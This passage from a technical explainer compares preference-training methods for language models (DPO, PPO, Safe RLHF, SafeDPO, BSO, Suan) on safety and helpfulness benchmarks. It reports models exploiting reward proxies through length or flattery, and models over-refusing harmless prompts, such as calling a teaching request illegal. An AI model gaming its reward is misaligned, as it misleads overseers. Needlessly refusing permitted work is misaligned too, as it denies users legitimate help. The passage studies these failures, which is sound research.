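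Nguyen and colleagues build something like early stopping into the loss. They multiply each pair's loss by the policy-to-reference probability ratios of its two answers, with a cap on the product. In the earlier displacement example, where the two log-probabilities fell by 4 and 9, the weight would be e^−13, or about two in a million, so the pair would have almost no further effect on training. DPO already computes these probabilities, so the weighting adds very little computation. In summarisation with a beta of 0.01, DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while the weighted version levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30.

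They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness. Two judges compared its answers with the preferred ones in the dataset:

| Training | Win rate by a reward model | Win rate by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| DPO with importance weights | 84.6% | 74.0% |

The weights improved results by about three points with either judge. The length penalty improved results according to the reward model but made them much worse according to GPT-4. At least one judge must be misleading, and a developer with only the reward model would have had no reason to suspect it.

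Using several reward models can help if they make different mistakes. A policy that maximises the lowest of their scores gains nothing from an answer that only one of them overrates. Barla and colleagues apply this idea to DPO by training several adapters on separate parts of the data. In simplified form, they take the lowest probability that any adapter gives each answer, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose three adapters give the apologetic harmful answer 2%, 3% and 60% of the time, and refuse otherwise. The lowest values are 2% for the harmful answer and 40% for the refusal, so the combined policy gives the harmful answer about 5% of the time, compared with about 22% under a plain average.

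With three adapters on Llama and two on Mistral, the win rate rose and then held steady instead of dropping. At their best checkpoints, the combined policies beat the starting model 76.1% of the time on Llama and 87.2% on Mistral. The better of two rival remedies, which strengthens DPO's regularisation, reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Each adapter adds about 0.5% to 1.5% to the model's parameter count, and total training computation stays about the same because each adapter sees only part of the data. Generation takes more computation for as long as the model is in use, because every adapter has to process each token. The combined policy also isn't a single set of weights, so it can't serve as the starting point for another training stage.

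For PPO, each extra 8-billion-parameter reward model takes another 16 GB of memory when frozen, plus time to train it and score every answer. An ensemble doesn't protect either method against faults in the labels. If the labellers consistently preferred apologies, every model in the ensemble would learn that preference.

To correct the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers, the developer can pause the run, collect comparisons of the policy's current answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a given distance d into k such rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, three rounds would raise the gain at the former peak from 1.8 to about 3.8. This figure is calculated, not measured, and assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that distances add up. By this estimate, each further round adds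 less than the one before, but its labels cost just as much. Fresh labels from the same people would also repeat any preference they have for flattery.

Written rules can close a loophole that developers already know about. If a rule gave every answer that names a poison a score of −0.5, whatever its tone, the best policy in the opening example would refuse almost every time at a beta of 0.1, instead of 29% of the time. Applying the rule usually requires a judge model, which makes scoring take more compute and can make mistakes that the policy learns to exploit. A rule against naming poisons would also not reduce sycophancy, which OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged when the company released the April update.

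## Learning from fixed answers or from the model's own

Likelihood displacement and over-optimisation both tend to get worse as a policy moves away from the answers in its training data. This is the main reason to expect PPO, which keeps sampling new answers, to produce safer models than DPO. Experiments only partly support this, because PPO has a very large lead on some safety data and none on others.

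### Coverage and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the answers in the training data and the answers the policy writes. It can exist from the start if another model wrote the preference pairs, and it usually grows as training changes the policy. Suppose every refusal of the dog request in a dataset is one formal sentence, but the policy refuses in a chatty paragraph. DPO then trains the policy on formal refusals, and its effect on chatty ones depends on how the network generalises.

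Coverage describes how well the source of the training answers reaches the answers that a policy might write. Song and colleagues assume that the training answers come from the reference model and measure coverage by the largest probability ratio:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If a policy names a poison in rhyming verse 10% of the time and the reference model does so 0.001% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 10,000, and the data probably contains no such verse. Global coverage requires a single limit on C for every possible policy, while local coverage requires one only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

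DPO's guarantee needs global coverage, while PPO's needs only local coverage. In both cases, the trained policy falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to C times the learned reward's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers. But a global limit must be at least as large as the number of possible answers, which is about 10^94 for answers of 20 tokens, so DPO's guarantee is useless for a real model.

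PPO has a better guarantee than DPO, but it is still loose. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. With scores between −2 and 2 and a beta of 0.05, that limit is 80. Song and colleagues point out that even a modest divergence can allow enormous probability ratios. The theory suggests that PPO is safer than DPO when coverage is poor, but it doesn't show how much safer.

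### The argument that the methods are equivalent

The case for expecting PPO and DPO to produce the same policy has four premises:

1. Both methods learn from the same preference pairs, and answers sampled later carry no new information about what labellers prefer.
2. For any reward, a formula gives the best policy under the objective that the methods share.
3. The reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards.
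4. Both kinds of training reach their optimum.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Under these conditions, and if the network can represent the best policy, the two methods have the same solutions regardless of how many pairs there are or how well they cover the possible answers. But each premise is open to objection.

A KL penalty can be measured on the policy's current answers without labelling them. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds such a penalty to DPO's loss. For a summarising model with 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49. It needs no reward model or value model, but the policy must generate answers during training. Its win rates remained below those reported for PPO.

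*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states that the formula for the best policy holds only if training can choose from all possible policies. A real network can represent only some of them. Shi and colleagues tested the consequences on PKU-SafeRLHF with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF beat an online version of DPO, so training on fresh answers didn't make up for the limited policy. When they restricted the reward model instead, DPO won.

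A DPO policy also has a harder task than a reward model of the same size. The reward model judges a finished answer, while DPO's implied reward is a sum over tokens, so the policy has to encode at every token how well the answer is likely to turn out. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n pairs, the reward model's error can shrink at a rate of k log d / n, but DPO's only at a rate of d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are about 345 and 1,000, so DPO would need roughly three times as many pairs to reach the same error, ignoring constants. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 safety pairs, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implied reward as data became scarcer.

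Swamy and colleagues explain online training's advantage mainly by a similar idea. Many tasks have a generation-verification gap: checking an answer is simpler than producing one. The reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from the pairs, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that do well under such rules. They found evidence against explanations that rely entirely on better regularisation, easier optimisation or more varied data for the reward model. Their experiments used summaries, so they don't establish whether the explanation holds for refusals.

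Real training also stops short of an exact optimum. Even if it didn't, DPO's loss can have many minima, including some very bad policies.

### A bad policy that minimises DPO's loss

Xu and colleagues show this with three answers and one preference pair. In terms of the dog request, the pair ranks a refusal above a harmful answer, and the third answer is unrelated text that appears nowhere in the data:

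| Policy | Refusal | Harmful answer | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One policy that minimises DPO's loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO's policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the harmful answer has a probability of zero, regardless of how the policy distributes the rest of the probability. PPO can't produce the policy in the second row, because its best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy PPO can find also minimises DPO's loss, but that PPO can't find every policy that does.

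But a real language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference model writes the unrelated text 0.1% of the time and splits the rest evenly. PPO's best policy gives the unrelated text a probability of 90% if the reward model scores it 8.4 times beta above the refusal. With a beta of 0.1, that is a gap of 0.84, so PPO would favor unrelated text that scores 2.34 over a refusal that scores 1.5. If the reference model wrote the unrelated text once in a million answers, the gap would have to be 1.53.

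A preference pair contains no information about a third answer, so PPO's reward model can also misjudge answers it hasn't seen, and the strict separation between PPO and DPO disappears once every reference probability is above zero. PPO still has some protection in practice, because it must sample the unrelated text before it can reinforce it. A run of 900 updates with 64 answers each would probably never produce text that appears once in a million answers. If the text did appear, an ordinary score from the reward model would keep it from spreading, a check that DPO lacks because it never scores the text.

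The counterexample also leaves out how DPO reaches its minimum when training starts from the reference model. If training could adjust each answer's score independently, DPO would raise the refusal's score, lower the harmful answer's and leave the unrelated text's unchanged. Raising the refusal's score by 2 and lowering the harmful answer's by 2 would reduce the unrelated text's probability from 0.1% to about 0.03%. The unrelated text could come to dominate only if updates meant for the other two answers also affected its score through shared parameters.

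Xu and colleagues tested both methods on a small network with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, although that answer was missing from the data. PPO's reward model also overrated unseen answers, but the KL penalty, applied to the policy's own samples, kept PPO from favouring them.

Song and colleagues criticise the counterexample for allowing arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward and for assuming noise-free labels. They prove that DPO can fail even when its implied reward is nearly correct on the reference model's answers. RLHF could fail in the same way if its reward model gave an unseen answer an unlimited score, but developers commonly clip or normalise scores. Like the counterexample, their proof relies on an answer that the reference model never writes, so it shows that DPO's loss permits this failure, not that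 it usually happens.

### PPO and DPO on SafeRLHF

The most striking evidence for PPO comes from Xu and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF. In each pair, they preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Evaluation models released with the dataset judged the results. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model from the dataset's creators:

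| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| The same SFT, then PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Further SFT on safe answers, then PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |
| Further SFT on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, second round | 99.7% | −3.27 |
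| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

The first SFT stage used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset whose answers differ from those in SafeRLHF. Further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers reduced this distribution shift and raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points, while PPO did well without this extra training. When both methods started from the model trained on safe answers and used the unfiltered dataset, PPO's safety rate was still about 28 points higher.

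Xu and colleagues started iterative DPO from the model after safe SFT. In each round, a reward model labelled the new answers, and the latest model served as the reference. The first round beat ordinary DPO by 15 points with the same starting model and loss, so the gain came from the new answers and their labels. By the second round, iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but still much less helpful.

Filtering the original pairs also made DPO safer. Removing pairs of two unsafe answers raised its safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8%, since those pairs could teach the policy to prefer one harmful answer to another. Removing pairs of two safe answers as well raised the rate to 95.8%, but helpfulness dropped from +2.46 to −2.86 because the remaining labels rewarded only safety.

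In their main benchmark table, Xu and colleagues list the 95.8% safety rate for DPO next to 99.5% for PPO on unfiltered data. DPO came this close to PPO with the benefit of safe SFT and filtering. With the same filtering, PPO's safety rate was 94.9%, slightly below DPO's, and its helpfulness score fell to −8.04 because it often refused to answer at all. The large gap on the full dataset disappeared when the pairs changed, so it came from how each algorithm handled those particular pairs.

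The experiment has some limits as evidence about the algorithms. Xu and colleagues put considerable work into tuning PPO's sensitive settings, but for DPO they varied the batch size and kept beta at 0.1. They report no repeated runs on this dataset. Small gains from tuning could not easily explain the gaps of 28 and 44 points, but another developer's DPO run could do better.

The pattern was similar on programming problems, where tests determine whether an answer is correct. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, a model trained with DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs solved none of the problems and wrote many meaningless fragments of code. PPO solved 22.4%, compared with 15.2% for SFT. Iterative DPO reached only 3.2%, so new answers and reliable labels weren't enough for DPO to do well on this harder task.

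### Where PPO's lead in safety comes from

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the methods on five datasets with the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same labelled pairs. The safety score combines ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, with XSTest. It was 91.8 before preference training:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 |
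| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |

PPO led DPO by 2.3 points on average, but DPO would lead by 0.2 points without the dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote on pairs of answers. Changing the dataset changed DPO's score by up to 26 points, while switching between PPO and DPO made a difference of less than one point on four of the five datasets.

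Training on Chatbot Arena data made the model less safe with both methods. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* suggests that the volunteers there tended to prefer more toxic answers. Safety fell less with PPO than with DPO, but perhaps only because PPO learned this preference less thoroughly. If so, PPO could also improve safety less than DPO when the labels favour safe answers.

DPO does well when the pairs are clear. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on about 9,700 general preference pairs and 10,800 from PKU-SafeRLHF. In each safety pair, one answer was safe and the other unsafe. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests:

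| Test set | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 19.5% | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| BeaverTails | 58.1% | 11.0% | 17.9% |
| DataAdvisor | 91.3% | 2.4% | 2.0% |

The last two test sets contain requests from outside the training data. DPO did better on two of the three test sets and slightly worse on the third, DataAdvisor. The comparison may understate what PPO can do, because Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6 after seeing false refusals rise steeply at higher values. DPO still made the model much safer, including on unfamiliar requests, without sampling any answers during training.

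These results fit Xu and colleagues' filtering experiment, in which both methods reached about 95% on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Such pairs are also less prone to likelihood displacement than pairs of two refusals. A developer who has many safe-unsafe pairs has less reason to use PPO for basic refusals than a developer whose data mixes safety with style or popularity.

### The same loss with fixed or fresh answers

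PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and their data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sampling. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore used the IPO loss throughout and changed only the source of the answers. The offline version used a fixed dataset. The online version sampled answers from the current policy, and a preference model trained on that same dataset chose the better one.

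Online training gave better results at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers had tuned the settings only for offline training. The difference between the peaks was smaller on Anthropic's harmlessness data than on helpfulness or summarisation.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the fixed dataset's coverage, the quality of its answers, the type of loss nor the size of the policy could explain it on its own. Offline policies were better at choosing the preferred answer in a pair but worse at writing answers, so ranking accuracy is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Offline training improved when the data came from a source close to the starting policy. These results suggest that a large and varied dataset is no substitute for answers like the model's own, but they don't contradict Song and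 colleagues' theorem, which concerns worst cases.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* examined how fresh the answers need to be. Its researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics and on general chat. Even the offline version used the starting model's own answers, so distribution shift could arise only during training. For semi-online DPO, the table gives the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model:

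| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Math500 measures accuracy on mathematics problems, and the other two tests use GPT-4 models to judge chat answers. Offline DPO gained about half as much as online DPO on each test. DPO and GRPO gave similar results once both used fresh answers, and each scored higher on one of the two chat tests. In these experiments, the freshness of the answers mattered more than the choice of loss.

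The answers didn't have to come from the latest policy. In mathematics, updating the generating model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. For chat, training was too unstable with updates every 100 steps, and updating every ten steps gave mixed results. Iterative DPO uses much longer intervals, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments even two rounds closed most of a gap in safety.

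Online DPO also has some of PPO's problems, and it isn't necessarily as stable as DPO's reputation suggests. Chat answers grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's higher scores for longer answers, and training on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. DPO runs often diverged suddenly. Raising a small constant in the Adam optimiser, which makes updates smaller when the gradient is close to zero, reduced the problem.

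None of these online runs measured refusals. The generation-verification gap suggests that fresh answers might matter most where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. A refusal of the dog request is easy both to recognise and to write, so online training may add little for plainly harmful requests. An answer that refuses to name a poison and also offers useful ways to deal with the barking is harder to write. Two results fit this account. Tang and colleagues found a smaller online advantage on harmlessness than on helpfulness, and Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. Neither experiment tested the explanation directly.

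### Why developers still choose DPO

Meta tried both PPO and DPO and chose DPO for Llama 3. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it reported that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests. Meta didn't publish a detailed comparison focused on safety.

Meta also repeated SFT and DPO over several rounds instead of training once on a fixed dataset. It mainly used recent preference data, with answers from the best models of earlier rounds, which kept the training answers closer to what the current policy would write. Llama 3's success therefore supports DPO with regularly renewed data more than it supports the cheaper approach of training once on an old public dataset.

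Developers can also use DPO before online training. Olmo 3, for example, went through DPO and then reinforcement learning on its own answers. The DPO stage takes little compute and teaches preferences for which labelled pairs already exist. The later stage can correct faults that appear only in the model's own answers, if its rewards cover them. A final stage that rewards only correct mathematics would not penalise the model if it stopped refusing the dog request.

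## Balancing refusal of harmful requests against help with harmless ones

A preference label records which of two answers is better, but not why. The reason matters in safety training because an answer can be better by being more helpful or less harmful. If a labeller compares a refusal of the dog request with detailed instructions, the instructions are more helpful but the refusal is safer. To give a single label, the labeller has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and labellers won't all weigh them the same way.

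The label also doesn't show which feature of the request justified the refusal. If refusal is the preferred response to every training request about killing or poisoning, two rules fit every label: refuse requests that would cause harm, or refuse requests that contain alarming words. A model that learns the second rule would refuse a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Only harmless prompts with similar wording can distinguish the two rules.

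### Training without harmless prompts

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) show how badly this balance can fail. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on prompts in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. Each harmful prompt came with a safe and an unsafe answer, but each harmless prompt had only one answer, so DPO could use only the harmful ones. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad, could use both kinds.

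| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO without SFT | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| SFT, then KTO on all prompts | 99.6% | 1.0% |

After SFT, DPO raised the refusal rate by less than one point on harmful prompts and by almost 23 points on harmless ones. The main cause was the lack of harmless prompts in the training data, not DPO's loss, since KTO did slightly worse than DPO when trained on the same prompts. Developers who use DPO can write a refusal for each harmless prompt and label it as the worse answer.

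### Separate scores for help and harm

Safe RLHF splits the label itself. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked labellers to mark each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then to rank the two answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The other labels train a cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is, with the loss

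$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big)$$

Here y₁ is the more harmful answer in the pair, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two terms give the scores a fixed zero, which an ordinary reward model lacks, so a positive cost means the answer is harmful and a negative cost means it is safe.

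The policy then has to maximise its average reward R while keeping its average cost below a limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

A larger d demands a lower average cost. To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that sets how much each unit of cost subtracts from the reward. PPO trains the policy on R − λC, with the usual KL penalty. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how training alternates between PPO updates to the policy and gradient steps on the multiplier. In its simplest form, with a step size α, such a step is

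$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{average cost} + d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while it stays within it.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to draw harmful responses from the current model. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original, and the adjustable multiplier balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting of the two scores.

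Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a second value model, which predicts costs, to PPO's four models. With 8 billion parameters each and three of them in training, the six models take 432 GB of memory, 1.5 times as much as PPO and three times as much as DPO.

### How the multiplier can overshoot

Suppose that training uses only two prompts, the dog request and the question about the frozen process, and that d is 0. Let a harmful answer to the dog request have a reward of 2 and a cost of 2. A helpful answer about the process also has a reward of 2, and a cost of −0.5, because the cost model finds its wording slightly worrying. A refusal of either has a reward of −1 and a cost of −2. The table gives R − λC for each answer:

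| Multiplier | Harmful answer, dog | Helpful answer, process | Refusal of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 1.35 | −0.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2.1 | −2.2 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.8 |

At a multiplier of 0.6, the policy does best by answering both prompts, which gives an average cost of (2 − 0.5)/2, or 0.75. With a step size of 1, the multiplier rises to 1.35, which is already high enough to reward the right behaviour on both prompts. But PPO changes the policy gradually, so the next batch may look almost the same. If its average cost is again 0.75, the multiplier rises to 2.1.

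Now refusing the process question scores higher than answering it, even though both responses are safe. The penalty becomes a bonus when the cost falls below zero, so a high multiplier rewards the policy for being safer than it needs to be. Once the policy refuses everything, the average cost is −2 and the multiplier drops to 0.1. The harmful answer then scores highest again, and the cycle can repeat.

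Any multiplier between 0.75 and 2 would give the right behaviour in this example. A smaller step size makes it easier for the multiplier to settle in that range, but the model breaks the limit for longer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, which can't oscillate, though the developer has to choose a good value in advance.

### Why a limit on the average leaves gaps

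Dai and colleagues first wrote a stricter condition, that every answer to every prompt must have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead.

When the limit applies to average cost, safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. If a policy refuses 99 prompts at a cost of −1 each and gives detailed poisoning instructions on the hundredth at a cost of 10, its average cost is −0.89, which meets the limit even with a d of 0.5. Adding more easy prompts to the training set would lower the average further without changing the dangerous answer.

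The trained policy may not even meet the limit on average, because training estimates the cost from samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for not formally guaranteeing that the limit is met, and proposes a version designed to meet it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of their mean. This comes closer to protecting individual prompts, because a rare but very high cost changes the distribution even when it barely moves the mean.

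### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, go back to the strict condition. They treat every unsafe answer as having a reward of minus infinity. In the formula for the best policy from the derivation of DPO, such an answer gets a probability of zero. They then show that a developer can train towards this policy by editing the preference pairs, which carry a helpfulness ranking and a safety label for each answer:

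- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

In a pair on the dog request, the labeller may have ranked the instructions as more helpful than the refusal. If so, the swap makes the refusal the preferred answer. In a pair on the frozen process that contains the right command and a refusal, both answers are safe, so the helpfulness ranking stays the same. The editing therefore doesn't in itself favour over-refusal, provided the dataset contains pairs like the second.

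SafeDPO also adds a safety margin Δ to DPO's loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m-(h_l-h_w)\Delta\big)$$

Here m is DPO's margin, and h is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The extra term matters only when a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one. In the main runs, Δ was 10 and beta was 0.1. With these values, a safe-unsafe pair starts with a weight of nearly 1 instead of 0.5, and its weight falls to 0.5 only when the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 100.

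This method needs no reward model, cost model, value model or sampling, so it takes about as much memory and computing time as DPO. It assumes that the safety labels are right, that the reference model gives safe answers some minimum probability on every prompt, and that training reaches the optimum. The last assumption is doubtful because the safe answer is always preferred in these pairs, so the loss has no minimum at a finite margin. Kim and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change the best policy, but a Δ of 50 made their trained model less helpful.

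They trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on XSTest, where GPT-5.1 judged the answers:

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness rankings | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs that prefer an unsafe answer | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness rankings | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
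| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

On XSTest, which has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, SafeDPO gave 31 fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF but 23 more needless refusals. Removing the training pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe had a much smaller effect than swapping the two answers in those pairs, since only swapping trains the model to make the unsafe answers less likely.

In comparing SafeDPO with Safe RLHF, Kim and colleagues ran Safe RLHF with a batch size of 8 to avoid running out of memory. Small batches can badly hurt PPO, which Safe RLHF uses, so the comparison may understate what Safe RLHF can do. In a separate test, five people judged answers to 100 questions and rated 93.2% of Safe RLHF's answers and 94.3% of SafeDPO's as safe, and about half of each as helpful.

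Liang and colleagues found that a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with Safe RLHF refused 21.2% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of benign factual questions. A DPO model refused 6.7% after training on pairs ranked by helpfulness when both answers were safe and by harmlessness otherwise. Liang and colleagues suspect that the PPO-type methods over-optimised the harmlessness score. Their own method adds and subtracts the weights of separately trained models. The resulting model refused 10.1% of benign questions when those models were trained with DPO, but 69.8% when they were trained with PPO.

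But the DPO model was also less safe. GPT-4o rated its answers 6.5 out of 10 for harmlessness, compared with 8.4 for Safe RLHF. Some of the difference in refusals therefore reflects how far each training run pushed the model towards safety. A fair comparison would use models that give harmful answers at the same rate.

### BSO

In SafeDPO an unsafe answer is infinitely bad. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, subtract a finite penalty K from its reward instead. The best policy then satisfies

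$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\cdot\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\cdot e^{-K(h_1-h_2)/\beta}$$

where p is the share of labellers who find answer 1 more helpful. In the dog example, the reference model gives the harmful answer four times as often as the refusal. If 88% of labellers find it more helpful and beta is 1, a K of 5 lowers the harmful answer's probability to about 17%, and a K of 10 lowers it to about 0.1%.

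BSO trains the policy until its own ratio between the two answers matches this target, a method called density ratio matching. Each choice of convex function gives a different measure of the mismatch, but in theory they all have the same best policy. One choice gives SafeDPO's loss, with K in place of Δ. BSO needs as few models as SafeDPO, and its largest runs, with 3 billion parameters, took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

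The theory assumes unlimited model capacity and pairs labelled for helpfulness alone. In practice, a very large K made training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues used a K of 30 and swapped and dropped pairs as SafeDPO does. The proof doesn't cover this combination. With their preferred mismatch measure, the formula taken literally gives a safe-unsafe pair a starting weight of about 10¹⁵, compared with 0.5 for a pair of two safe answers. A cap on the gradient limits the step size, but the safe-unsafe pairs would still far outweigh the others in their batch.

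BSO was safer and more helpful than SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on two small models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, but it was sensitive to its settings. Safety fell again when K reached 40, and both safety and helpfulness collapsed when a second setting, which controls how fast the weights grow, rose from 0.2 to 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues didn't use an over-refusal benchmark, so the gain in average helpfulness doesn't show whether BSO's models would answer the question about the frozen process.

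### DPO and its relatives on eight base models

The broadest measurements of over-refusal come from Cherednichenko and Klypa. They gave eight base models the same SFT, trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on four sets of harmful requests and two of harmless ones. The table averages their results over the eight models, with quality on AlpacaEval scored from 1 to 5:

| Training | Attack success, four sets | XSTest over-refusal | OR-Bench over-refusal | Quality |
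|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

DPO and SafeDPO nearly eliminated harmful answers, but they also refused between about a sixth and a third of the harmless prompts. One of those prompts asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching, and the DPO model replied that this was illegal. SafeDPO's low attack success is partly misleading because some of its models wrote answers too poor to help an attacker. IPO eliminated well under half of the harmful answers.

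Suan, the method Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, separates two jobs that DPO's loss combines. One term widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer under the policy itself. The other pulls each answer's probability back towards the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}+\tau\right)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\!\left(\frac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

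The second term counters likelihood displacement. In the earlier displacement example, with a beta of 0.1, it adds 0.13 to the loss when the first log-probability rises by 2 and the second falls by 3, but 0.51 when they fall by 4 and 9 respectively.

Beta also behaved more predictably in Suan than in DPO or SafeDPO. In the Llama-3.1 sweep where DPO's answer quality collapsed at a beta of 0.01, a higher beta always kept Suan closer to the reference model. The sweep covered only one of the eight models.

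Suan's advantage should be discounted somewhat. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned τ and beta for their own method but used published defaults for the others, and they chose τ on three of the benchmarks used in the final comparison. The choice of τ alone can't explain the result, since Suan's XSTest over-refusal rate on Llama-3.1 varied only from 7.0% to 9.1% with τ, while DPO's rate was 20.2%. But DPO might have done better with tuning. Kim and colleagues' DPO model, trained on harmlessness rankings from the same family of data with a much lower learning rate, refused only 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Suan's models also gave harmful answers about twice as often as DPO's, so part of their lower over-refusal comes from refusing less in general.

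### Rewards based on written rules

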